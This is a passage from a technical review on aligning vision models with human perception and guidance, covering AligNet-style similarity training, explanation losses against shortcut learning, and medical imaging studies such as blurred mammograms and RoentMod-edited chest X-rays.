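These choices mostly come from the odd-one-out task that Mahner and colleagues used, in which a model's most similar pair stays together. Researchers compute the similarity $S$ of a pair from the model's representations, the lists of numbers in one of its last layers, for example by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities. For pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ stay together is

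$$p(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. Suppose a model represents each picture by two numbers, the first for the background and the second for the kind of animal. The fox is (1, 0.5), the starfish (1, −0.5) and the cat (0, 0.5).

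| Pair that stays together | Odd one out | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after reweighting | Probability after reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 0.75 | 51% | −0.75 | 13% |
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 0.25 | 31% | 1.00 | 76% |
| Starfish and cat | Fox | −0.25 | 19% | −1.00 | 10% |

In the last two columns, we halve every background number and double every animal number. The model now makes the human choice, although its representations contain no new information. This reweighting is a simple case of a linear transformation, which multiplies each representation by a matrix $W$ and can also combine different numbers.

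### Scaling alone did not bring human choices

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many networks with 1.46 million human choices about THINGS, the collection of 1,854 objects that Mahner and colleagues also used. The noise ceiling was about 67% of the choices, while guessing would match 33%. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with people (0.10). More parameters and different architectures did not consistently improve agreement, but the training data and objective made a large difference.

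The researchers then fitted a matrix $W$ to each network by maximising the probability of the human choices, and tested it on objects they had left out. Agreement improved substantially, and it also improved on two other datasets, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. After this step, the networks trained on the largest datasets matched 60% to 61.5% of the THINGS choices. Those trained on images with text had seen from 400 million to 6.6 billion images but were about equally close to people, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap. Food and animals were easy to recover from the representations, while sports-related and royal objects were harder.

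A transformation fitted only to human choices can damage a network for other uses. For example, it may bring all dogs together and lose some of the differences between breeds. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes a 2023 remedy called gLocal, which changes the overall arrangement of the representations but preserves which pictures are close neighbours. According to the paper, gLocal maintains or slightly improves performance on later tasks.

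### AligNet: a stand-in for human judges

THINGS has too few pictures for retraining whole networks on the human choices. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the networks overfitted and almost always became worse at classifying ImageNet pictures from one example per category. Their alternative, AligNet, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, uses the human data to build a teacher model, which then labels far more pictures.

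The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained to match images with text. The researchers kept it frozen and fitted a linear transformation to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. They trained the transformation to reproduce the estimated probability of people giving each of the three answers, rather than a single answer, so that the teacher's uncertainty would match people's. A penalty kept the transformation close to a uniform rescaling, to help preserve which images were close together in the original representation. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

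The researchers then grouped the ImageNet pictures into clusters according to the teacher's representations. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's three probabilities, without collecting any human judgements.

Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. For one triplet, the objective is

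$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\sigma(S^{\text{teacher}})\,\Big\|\,\sigma(S^{\text{student}}/\tau)\Big) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the softmax from above, $\tau$ rescales the student's similarities and $\theta_0$ is the student's parameters before this training. If the student gave the first set of probabilities in the fox table and the teacher gave the second, the first term would be 0.46. The second term discourages the student from moving far from what it had already learned.

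The researchers also trained students on a teacher without the human transformation, to separate the effect of the human choices from the effect of copying a strong network. The table gives the share of THINGS choices that each of three students matched.

| Student | Before | Teacher without human choices | Teacher with human choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
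| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained on images with text | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

For ViT-B, about half of the gain came from copying the teacher. For the other two, nearly all of it required the human choices.

A new dataset called Levels, with judgements from 473 people, shows where the students improved. On triplets from three broadly different categories, they matched the majority's choice 35% to 57% of the time before AligNet and 66% to 69% afterwards. A single participant matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. A model can beat this figure because individual people are noisier than the majority. When all three pictures came from one category, the gains were smaller, and the student that had agreed best with people, DINOv1, did not improve at all. The students' uncertainty also became more human. On the broad triplets,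 its correlation with people's response times rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, matched the majority on 61.3% of the broad triplets without this training. It answered in words, so its score does not measure its internal similarities, but large models may now be closer to human choices than the 2022 results suggest.

### Does it help under distribution shift?

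Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students by freezing them and training a simple classifier on their representations. With one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, it rose for every student, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It also rose throughout BREEDS, a set of four tests in which the classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles.

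The BREEDS result is weaker evidence than it seems. BREEDS and the AligNet triplets both take their categories from ImageNet, so the shift was new only to the classifier on top. The students may already have learned to place poodles near other dogs.

AligNet did not improve every result. SigLIP students became slightly worse on corrupted images and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, the effect on variants of ImageNet was negligible or negative. DINOv1 also matched people's judgements of which distorted image patches looked alike slightly less well, although this task depends on fine visual detail that AligNet was not meant to teach.

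In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests with one labelled picture, most of the improvement remained when the teacher had no human transformation, so it came from copying a strong network on well-chosen triplets. Human choices added a small benefit in 80 of 110 combinations. They made a larger difference to how the students arranged pictures. Without them, ViT-B moved pictures of the same kind of object further apart, apparently because it gave more weight to colour and style. When the researchers showed people cases where the two versions disagreed, every participant sided more often with the version trained on human choices.

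### Learning a new rule

People more often have to work out which of an object's features matters for a goal than judge how similar it is to other objects. In 2024, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues tested whether networks' representations predict how people work out which feature matters (*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*).

In one task, 91 people delivered each picture to one of two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes, then found out whether they had chosen correctly. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the other task, 82 people chose between two pictures, and the reward depended on the same kind of feature. No picture appeared twice, so participants could succeed only by generalising, and they did so within a few trials.

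For each of 86 networks, the researchers used the network's representations to train a simple linear model on the pictures a participant had already seen. They then used the linear model's prediction for the next picture to predict the participant's choice. Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Several of them predicted people's choices better than the feature that defined the rule, probably because they also captured some of people's mistakes. Larger networks also did better, unlike in the 2022 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues. Network size may matter more for learning a rule than for judging similarity, but the largest networks often had more training data too.

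The 86 networks included three groups that other researchers had trained to agree with people: harmonized networks, gLocal networks and DreamSim, which learned from human judgements of image similarity. None of these methods consistently improved the prediction of human choices. The result is especially poor for gLocal, which had learned from THINGS choices, because the hidden rules used features that researchers had derived from such choices. Harmonization and gLocal did improve average accuracy on the tasks. A representation can therefore make a human category easier to learn without making the learner's choices more like a person's. The study predates AligNet's publication in *Nature* and did not test it.

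### Training on people's answers, including the wrong ones

People's ordinary classifications are another source of human choices. Hou (2026), in *HumanDec*, compared two ways of training on the same distorted pictures, which people had sorted into 16 categories. One used the correct label as the target, and the other used the distribution of people's answers. If the shares of people choosing each category are $h_k$ and the model's probabilities are $p_k$, the loss for an image is

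$$-\sum_{k} h_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose six of ten people call a blurred bear a bear and four call it a dog. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.67. One that assigns them 98% and 2% has a loss of 1.58, although both models choose "bear". Training on human choices can lower accuracy when most people are wrong. If six of the ten had said "dog", the same loss would train the model to say "dog" too.

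Hou trained four small vision-language models on either human choices or correct labels, leaving out blurred images, noisy images or sketches in turn. Running each setup three times gave 36 comparisons on the kind of image left out. Models trained on human choices predicted people's answers better in all 36, and clearly better in 32. Models trained on correct labels were clearly more accurate in 22 comparisons, and those trained on human choices in only two.

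Several controls suggest that the models learned something about particular images. For two of the models, Hou replaced each image's human answers with the average answers for its category, with another model's predictions, or with the answers to a similar image. The real answers gave better predictions in 53 of 54 comparisons, and the other was inconclusive.

The advantage did not carry over to ImageNet16H, a separate experiment with different images, participants and procedures. There, training on correct labels predicted people's answers better in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. A version of CLIP with no training on these human answers also beat the human-trained models in 29. However, when a person made a mistake, the human-trained models still chose the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. Because the two experiments differed in several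 ways, it is hard to say why the rest of the advantage disappeared.

In the main experiments, Hou also froze the part of each model that processes the image and trained only the language part. The models could therefore learn to use their existing visual features differently, but could not learn new ones. In eight comparisons on ImageNet16H, training the visual part as well never clearly improved predictions of human answers and made them worse in five.

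### When similarity training helps or hurts

The effect on later tasks depends on which similarities people judge. AligNet's human data mostly concern what objects are. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead used judgements of overall visual similarity, which also reflect scene layout, the subject's position and camera angle. Networks tuned on these judgements improved at several tasks that depend on such properties, including counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures and dividing an image into its parts.

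*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that similarity training helps retrieval but may hurt classification, and that broad and fine-grained judgements affect later tasks differently. The harm to classification is plausible, because a network that groups pictures with the same layout may be worse at separating two species photographed in the same pose. Conversely, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation, all of which usually improve classification, consistently reduced vision transformers' agreement with people about distorted images.

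Training a model on broader categories can also make its representations more like people's, without using human judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a similar one trained on only 64 broad classes. The 64-class network matched human similarity judgements better. Reducing the other network's representations to their main dimensions did not close the gap, so the 64-class network had learned something that the other had not. Both networks had an old, simple design, and it is unclear whether large modern ones would behave the same way.

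People's judgements also change with context, which no fixed arrangement can capture. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, use the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picks the dog, because the other two are vehicles. People who had just compared the pictures with a deer picked the canoe, because the other two contain animals. To model this, the researchers made the similarity depend on the context picture $c$:

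$$S_{ij|c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two representations, and a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context picture. A picture of a deer, for example, can increase the weight of animal features for that one choice. This improved the prediction of people's choices by up to 15%, and it helped both ordinary networks and those already trained with AligNet. The features people use depend on what they are comparing, so agreement on general similarity may be weak evidence of agreement on a specific task such as reading an X-ray.

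### The same arrangement from different evidence

Even a perfect match on similarity would not determine which features a model uses to decide. In the fox, starfish and cat example, suppose a classifier on top of the original model used only the background number. Reweighting halves that number, but the classifier can double its weight on it and give the same answer for every picture. Reweighting makes the animal feature easier to learn from a few examples, which may be why similarity training often helps with one labelled picture per category. But a classifier with plenty of data can still rely on the background.

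AligNet changes the whole network, so a classifier cannot always undo its effect in this way. But its loss compares only the similarities between whole pictures, not the evidence the network uses to judge them. Before the training, ViT-B placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. A network could do this by recognising the lizard's body or by associating a certain kind of rock with lizards.

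A triplet can distinguish two features only if they favour different answers. The fox, starfish and cat distinguish background from kind of animal in this way. To distinguish pneumonia from a hospital's marker, a triplet would need two patients with pneumonia from different hospitals and a healthy patient from one of those hospitals. A radiologist would pick the healthy patient as the odd one out, while a model that relied on the marker would pick the patient from the other hospital. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 data could not provide such a triplet because all the positive images came from one source. Even millions of correct human choices about those data might not have taught the network to ignore the marker.

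## Does training for agreement change what a model relies on?

A network can match people's similarity judgements and still classify by the background. It can also lower an explanation loss by changing only its attribution map, which is a proxy for the features it uses. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it.

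Changing only the map is possible in practice. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned standard image classifiers with a penalty on their maps, much like an explanation loss but designed to make the maps misleading. The fine-tuning changed the maps radically without hurting accuracy, and it also changed kinds of map that the penalty had not used. Developers who use an explanation loss are not trying to deceive anyone, so this result doesn't show that their training usually has the same effect.

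### Clothes with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues built a benchmark to separate changes in maps from changes in behaviour. Each image shows an item of clothing pasted onto a photograph, and the network must identify which of ten categories the item belongs to. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the category in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. One test set kept the same rate, and another assigned the shortcut at random.

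They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer. Besides ordinary training, they tried four objectives from Ying and colleagues' work on visual question answering. Sufficiency and Uncertainty are forms of input masking, while Invariance and Alignment are explanation losses on input gradients.

| Objective | What it rewards |
| --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | the right answer when only the clothing is visible |
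| Uncertainty | equal probabilities for all categories when the clothing is hidden |
| Invariance | little attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | an attribution map similar to the outline of the clothing |

If 70% of the attribution lies on the clothing, for example, the Invariance loss is 0.3.

With ordinary training, stronger shortcuts raised the ResNet's accuracy on the matching test set and lowered it on the one with random shortcuts. Sufficiency helped most on random shortcuts, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 points for the two explanation losses. It worked best against squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less well against the colour cast, which also covers the clothing. When the training images contained no shortcut, no objective helped noticeably.

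All these gains are somewhat optimistic because, for each objective, the researchers report whichever of five loss weights did best on the random-shortcut test itself. A gain as small as 1.6 points could come partly from picking the best of five.

To find out which evidence the networks used, the researchers also showed them the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. Their measure, foreground preference, is the difference in accuracy:

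$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A network that is right on 70% of the clothing-only images and 90% of the shortcut-only images has a preference of −20 points. The ordinary ResNet did better with the square alone than with the clothing alone, even when the square had matched the category in only half of the training images. Sufficiency raised the preference most reliably, again for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. But this comparison favours Sufficiency because the method trains on clothing against a plain background, just as in the clothing-only test. The accuracy test with random shortcuts uses complete images, so it doesn't have this problem.

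The researchers measured plausibility as the share of attribution on the clothing, using six kinds of attribution map. Invariance and Alignment raised it the most, by up to 14 points on average. The increase was clearest in the three gradient-based kinds, and weaker and less consistent in the three that measure how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden.

To measure fidelity, they removed pixels in 5% steps, once starting with those the map ranked most important and once starting with the least important. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after $i$ steps of removing the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise. Let $L_i$ be the same for the least important pixels. The score is

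$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

A faithful map scores high because removing its highest-ranked pixels changes the model's answer early and removing its lowest-ranked pixels changes it late. The cube gives the early steps most of the weight. With 20 steps, for instance, the eleventh counts an eighth as much as the first.

Neither masking nor explanation losses reliably raised fidelity. When backgrounds matched the category 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved the ResNet's accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six kinds of map. When the researchers combined the four objectives to counter the most predictive square, accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility all improved, but fidelity fell again. They suggest training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's decisions. An ordinary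 network's map can score high on fidelity because it correctly marks the square the network relies on.

How well masking works also depends on how thoroughly it removes the shortcut. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a case in which training only adds noise to the shortcut. One relevant input equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$, while each of $D$ shortcut pixels equals the label exactly. If the independent noise added to each shortcut pixel has variance 1, the fitted linear model gives the relevant input a weight of $K/(K+D)$ and the shortcut pixels a combined weight of $D/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, a shortcut of one pixel gets 9% of the weight, but a square of 16 pixels gets 62%, because the noise averages out across the pixels. Adding a gradient penalty to this kind of training helped most when there were many irrelevant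 pixels, so explanation losses may still be useful alongside changes to the images.

### When plausible maps go with right answers

The four objectives had done better in their original setting, where Ying and colleagues tested them on questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Exact outlines of the relevant objects are available for these scenes, and plausibility here is the rank correlation between the model's map and those outlines. The test questions had a different mix of answers from the training questions.

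| Training | Accuracy on shifted test | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency, keeping the relevant parts | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Sufficiency, keeping random parts | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| All four objectives | 43.8% | 0.23 |
| All four objectives, random guidance | 33.3% | – |

Random guidance made the combined method worse than ordinary training, so its gain depended on the right guidance. But keeping random parts of the picture produced more than half the gain from keeping the relevant parts, so some of the benefit of masking requires no human guidance.

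Alignment alone gained 4.8 points here, much more than explanation losses gained on the clothing images. One plausible reason is that this model received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, which may make it easier for a loss on the map to change what the model uses. Another is that the shortcut was in the questions rather than the pictures, so anything that made the model use the picture more could have helped.

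The most accurate version had less plausible maps than the ordinary model. Across models, average plausibility hardly correlated with accuracy (0.14). The researchers then grouped four million individual predictions by the fidelity of their maps. In the highest-fidelity group, the chance of a right answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible maps to about 90% for the most plausible. In the lowest-fidelity group, plausibility made essentially no difference.

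This fits the view that a plausible map is good evidence only if it is also faithful. But it doesn't show that making a faithful map more plausible improves answers, since an easy question could lead to both a clear map and a right answer.

### Better predictions with worse maps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that a network which generalises well will have saliency maps that cover the right anatomy. They used two X-ray tasks, each with and without a planted shortcut, and trained ten networks for every method.

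In one task, the networks had to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or from the back. In the training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, but in the test images most came from the other, so a network that relied on the view would have an AUC below 0.5. Radiologists had drawn boxes to show where the disease was.

| Training | AUC, shifted test | Overlap of map and boxes, shifted test | AUC with no shortcut in training or test |
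| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Pixels outside the boxes shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Similar internal activity for whole and shuffled images | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the score difference | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty from 2017 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The method that predicted best under the shift had slightly worse maps than ordinary training. The one with the best maps predicted only as well as guessing, though that was still much better than being misled by the view. Maps from integrated gradients and occlusion were no better guide to which network would generalise.

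The other task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital datasets. Two methods improved both the maps and the predictions under the shift. Shuffling pixels raised AUC the most, from 0.70 to 0.77, but did not improve the input-gradient maps. The guidance was crude, a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

A likely reason for the mismatch is that the view affects the whole X-ray, including the part inside the boxes, so a network could look only at the lungs and still recognise the view. The researchers acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a shortcut inside the marked region. They also ran a synthetic task in which the shortcut was a separate box in the corner, and in that task better maps did go with better predictions.

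### Gains from random guidance

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, investigated why HINT, which trains a model to rank image regions as people do, works as well with random maps as with human ones. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training answers but less common in the test answers, so anything that weakens a model's tendency to answer "no" helps on the test. The ordinary model got 41.1% of the yes/no questions right, while HINT got 65.2% with human maps and 66.9% with random ones.

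Training accuracy supports this explanation. It fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with human maps and to 72.0% with random ones, as though the model was relying less on the pattern of the training answers. HINT lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a version of the dataset where the test answers follow the same pattern as the training answers.

The researchers then tried a loss that uses no maps and pushes the score of every possible answer, including the right one, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.9%, slightly above HINT's 48.2%.

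Training with human maps made the model's maps slightly more similar to people's, raising their rank correlation from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 for random maps. But in 70% of the HINT model's correct answers, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that poor guidance and poor tests hide the benefit of such methods. Researchers often mark a detected object as relevant because it overlaps the right location, even if the model's description of it lacks the information needed for the answer. On one dataset, matching by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, while matching by content marked 2.6, so more than half of the objects marked by location were irrelevant. Errors like these could make human guidance perform more like random guidance, so the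 comparison is fair only if the human maps are good. But these errors don't explain why random maps raised accuracy by eight points.

### Guidance that did change behaviour

Some explanation losses have passed harder tests. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack in metal from measurements of how the surface moves under load. An ordinary network tends to rely on the crack's path, where these measurements contain errors. Physics predicts where the stress around a crack tip is high, so the researchers could calculate the target maps without annotators. They also tried deliberately misleading targets and trained ten networks for each.

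| Target map | Error on similar data | Outputs with exactly one tip, different specimens | Deletion score, before → after guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| High-stress area, all or nothing | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High-stress area, graded | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |

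A lower deletion score means higher fidelity. Both physical targets reduced error and raised fidelity, while both misleading ones lowered fidelity, which is good evidence that the content of the target mattered. But under distribution shift, only the all-or-nothing physical target helped. The graded one did worse than no guidance, so even a physically correct target can fail. The shifted test also checks only whether the network marks a single connected area, not whether that area is in the right place.

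Dembinsky and colleagues cite this study as a reason not to reject explanation losses altogether. Talies and colleagues themselves say that tasks with such a target are hard to find.

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, give more direct evidence that an explanation loss can stop a network from using a shortcut. Their loss penalises attribution outside the object in maps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise three dog breeds from photographs in which a circle, triangle or square in the background indicated the breed. They then tested the networks with the same shapes, without shapes, and with shapes that indicated the wrong breed. The table gives F1 scores.

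| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Loss on Grad-CAM maps | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty from 2017 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Loss on relevance propagation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary, on photographs without shapes | – | 0.56 | – |

The network trained with relevance propagation ignored the shapes and did about as well as one trained without them. The network trained with the gradient penalty also did well without shapes, but misleading shapes lowered its score to 0.30. It had learned to recognise the dogs but still relied on a shape when one was present, which a test that only removed the shapes would not have shown.

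The kind of map seems to matter. When the researchers replaced relevance propagation with the gradient multiplied by the input, the network still ignored the shapes on the dog photographs. But on X-rays with planted shapes, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.42 when the shapes were misleading, while the relevance propagation version stayed at 0.78. The explanation losses tested on the clothing images all used input gradients, so their weak results may not apply to every kind of map.

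Bassi and colleagues also show a risk of masking. A network trained only on X-rays with everything but the lungs removed scored 0.65 on masked images from other hospitals, but 0.22 on whole ones. Viviano and colleagues' networks trained with shuffled pixels also never saw a whole X-ray in training, which may be why they did so badly on the pneumonia task without a shortcut. Sufficiency avoids this problem by keeping the original images in the training set.

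### Tests for a convincing study

A higher score or a better map can thus have several causes. Four tests help to separate them:

1. Train the same network with maps from other images, or with random maps. If it gains as much, the human information was not responsible. Maps from other images are the stricter control because they have realistic shapes and sizes, which is why Knights and Sarch and colleagues used mismatched gaze.
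2. Test on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and choose the loss weight on different data. It also helps to report accuracy on the training data, as Shrestha and colleagues recommend, since a large drop suggests that the model has merely forgotten a pattern.
3. Remove the suspected shortcut from the test images, then make it point to the wrong answer, and see whether the decisions change.
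4. Compute attribution maps with a method that played no part in training.

Ying and colleagues found that tests on altered images did not improve predictions of a model's accuracy under the shift, so these tests can't replace a shifted test set. Accuracy on ordinary test data alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under the shift. Adding scores for how the model responded when relevant or irrelevant parts of those images were missing gave 0.85. The results on the clothing images show that ordinary accuracy is not a safe substitute either.

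An explanation map from another method can reveal a problem but cannot prove that a shortcut is gone. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, applied the 2017 gradient penalty to Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with a grey square in one corner. The share of the square highlighted by input gradients fell from 23% to zero. It fell only from 39% to 13% with Grad-CAM, and from 60% to 32% with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on partly hidden images.

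Yet test accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without squares. The remaining highlights may therefore reflect errors in the maps more than any harmful reliance on the square. HINT raised accuracy to 96.6% even though the share of the square that Grad-CAM highlighted increased from 39% to 47%. When maps and accuracy conflict like this, changing the square and recording the network's answers is a more direct test of whether the network relies on it.

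## What does agreement with clinicians' features bring in medical diagnosis?

A diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features can delay a patient's treatment or lead to a needless biopsy. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) cite a skin cancer classifier that performed as well as dermatologists and was approved as a medical device in Europe. It had learned to associate surgical markings on the skin with melanoma, and its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external validation.

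Models that rely on shortcuts tied to one hospital's equipment or patients tend to fail at another, as the COVID-19 and pneumonia detectors did. Besides hospital markers and medical devices, *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists a patient's age, sex and size as possible shortcuts, since networks can estimate all three from an X-ray. Clouding in a lung, by contrast, has a physiological link to pneumonia that should hold at any hospital.

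Clinicians can also check a model's finding if it rests on signs they can assess. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" on a screen can look for clouding in the lungs and overrule the model if there is none. If the model relied on how bright a particular scanner's images are, the radiologist would have nothing to check, even when the diagnosis was right. The model doesn't have to copy everything a doctor does for this to work, and a second reader whose errors differ from the doctor's can be valuable.

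### Blurring mammograms

Makino and colleagues removed fine detail from mammograms to test whether networks and radiologists use different features. They prepared nine versions of each of 720 screening exams, one sharp and eight increasingly blurred. Ten radiologists read every exam once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. Five networks trained on sharp images classified every version.

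Since no radiologist saw the same exam twice, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of blur from everything else. It gives the probability that reader $r$ calls case $n$ malignant at blur level $s$ as

$$\sigma\big(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g$ is the type of lesion. The terms $b_g$, $\mu_n$ and $\nu_{r,g}$ allow for the lesion type, the individual case and the reader's own tendencies. That leaves $\gamma_{s,g}$ as the effect of blur on that type of lesion. They also measured how well the predictions separated malignant cases from the rest.

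Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks. Blurring the images made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting malignant ones, so the test could not show whether they use different features. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists' performance but clearly worsened the networks', because the networks were relying on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. This difference between radiologists and networks disappeared when the researchers pooled the two types of lesion.

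Much of that detail was outside the lesions. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside these regions harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image.

The researchers then trained networks on blurred images. These networks separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images, so the fine detail wasn't needed and the earlier drop came mostly from distribution shift. For microcalcifications, part of the drop remained, as one would expect, since they are themselves fine specks. Networks could thus do without a feature that radiologists ignore with little loss in performance, although this doesn't show that they used the radiologists' features instead. The study included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, and its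 networks are now several generations old.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Blur removes many kinds of information at once. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod to make a more specific change, adding a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while leaving the rest of the image alone. It combines RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, with a general image-editing method, and needs no further training.

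A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited X-rays without knowing which disease each edit was meant to add. They raised no doubts about the realism of 93% of them, though the study included no real X-rays for comparison. The researchers dropped emphysema and lung nodules because these appeared less reliably in the edited images. For the six diseases they kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images.

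They then gave normal X-rays and their edited versions to four existing models. Because the models' probabilities aren't directly comparable, they converted each prediction to a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole collection. In every model, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. Ark+, a large model trained on several public collections, was affected least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Part of what the models learned seems to be that sick patients tend to have several diseases.

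But some of these changes may be correct. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images in which RoentMod was prompted to add something else, and in 92% of those with added edema (fluid in the lungs). A model that predicts an enlarged heart in an image that shows one is correct. A higher prediction of hernia after adding edema is harder to justify. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also leave traces that people cannot see. Running an X-ray through the editor without adding a disease would help measure the effect of these traces.

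To correct the shortcuts, the researchers trained a network on 65,315 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 136,000 generated ones. For each artificial patient, the generated set included a normal X-ray and versions with different diseases added. The table compares this network's AUC with that of a public network trained only on real NIH X-rays. The MIMIC-CXR dataset comes from a hospital in Boston and PadChest from one in Spain.

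| Finding | NIH, real only → with edited | MIMIC-CXR, real only → with edited | PadChest, real only → with edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 |
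| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 |

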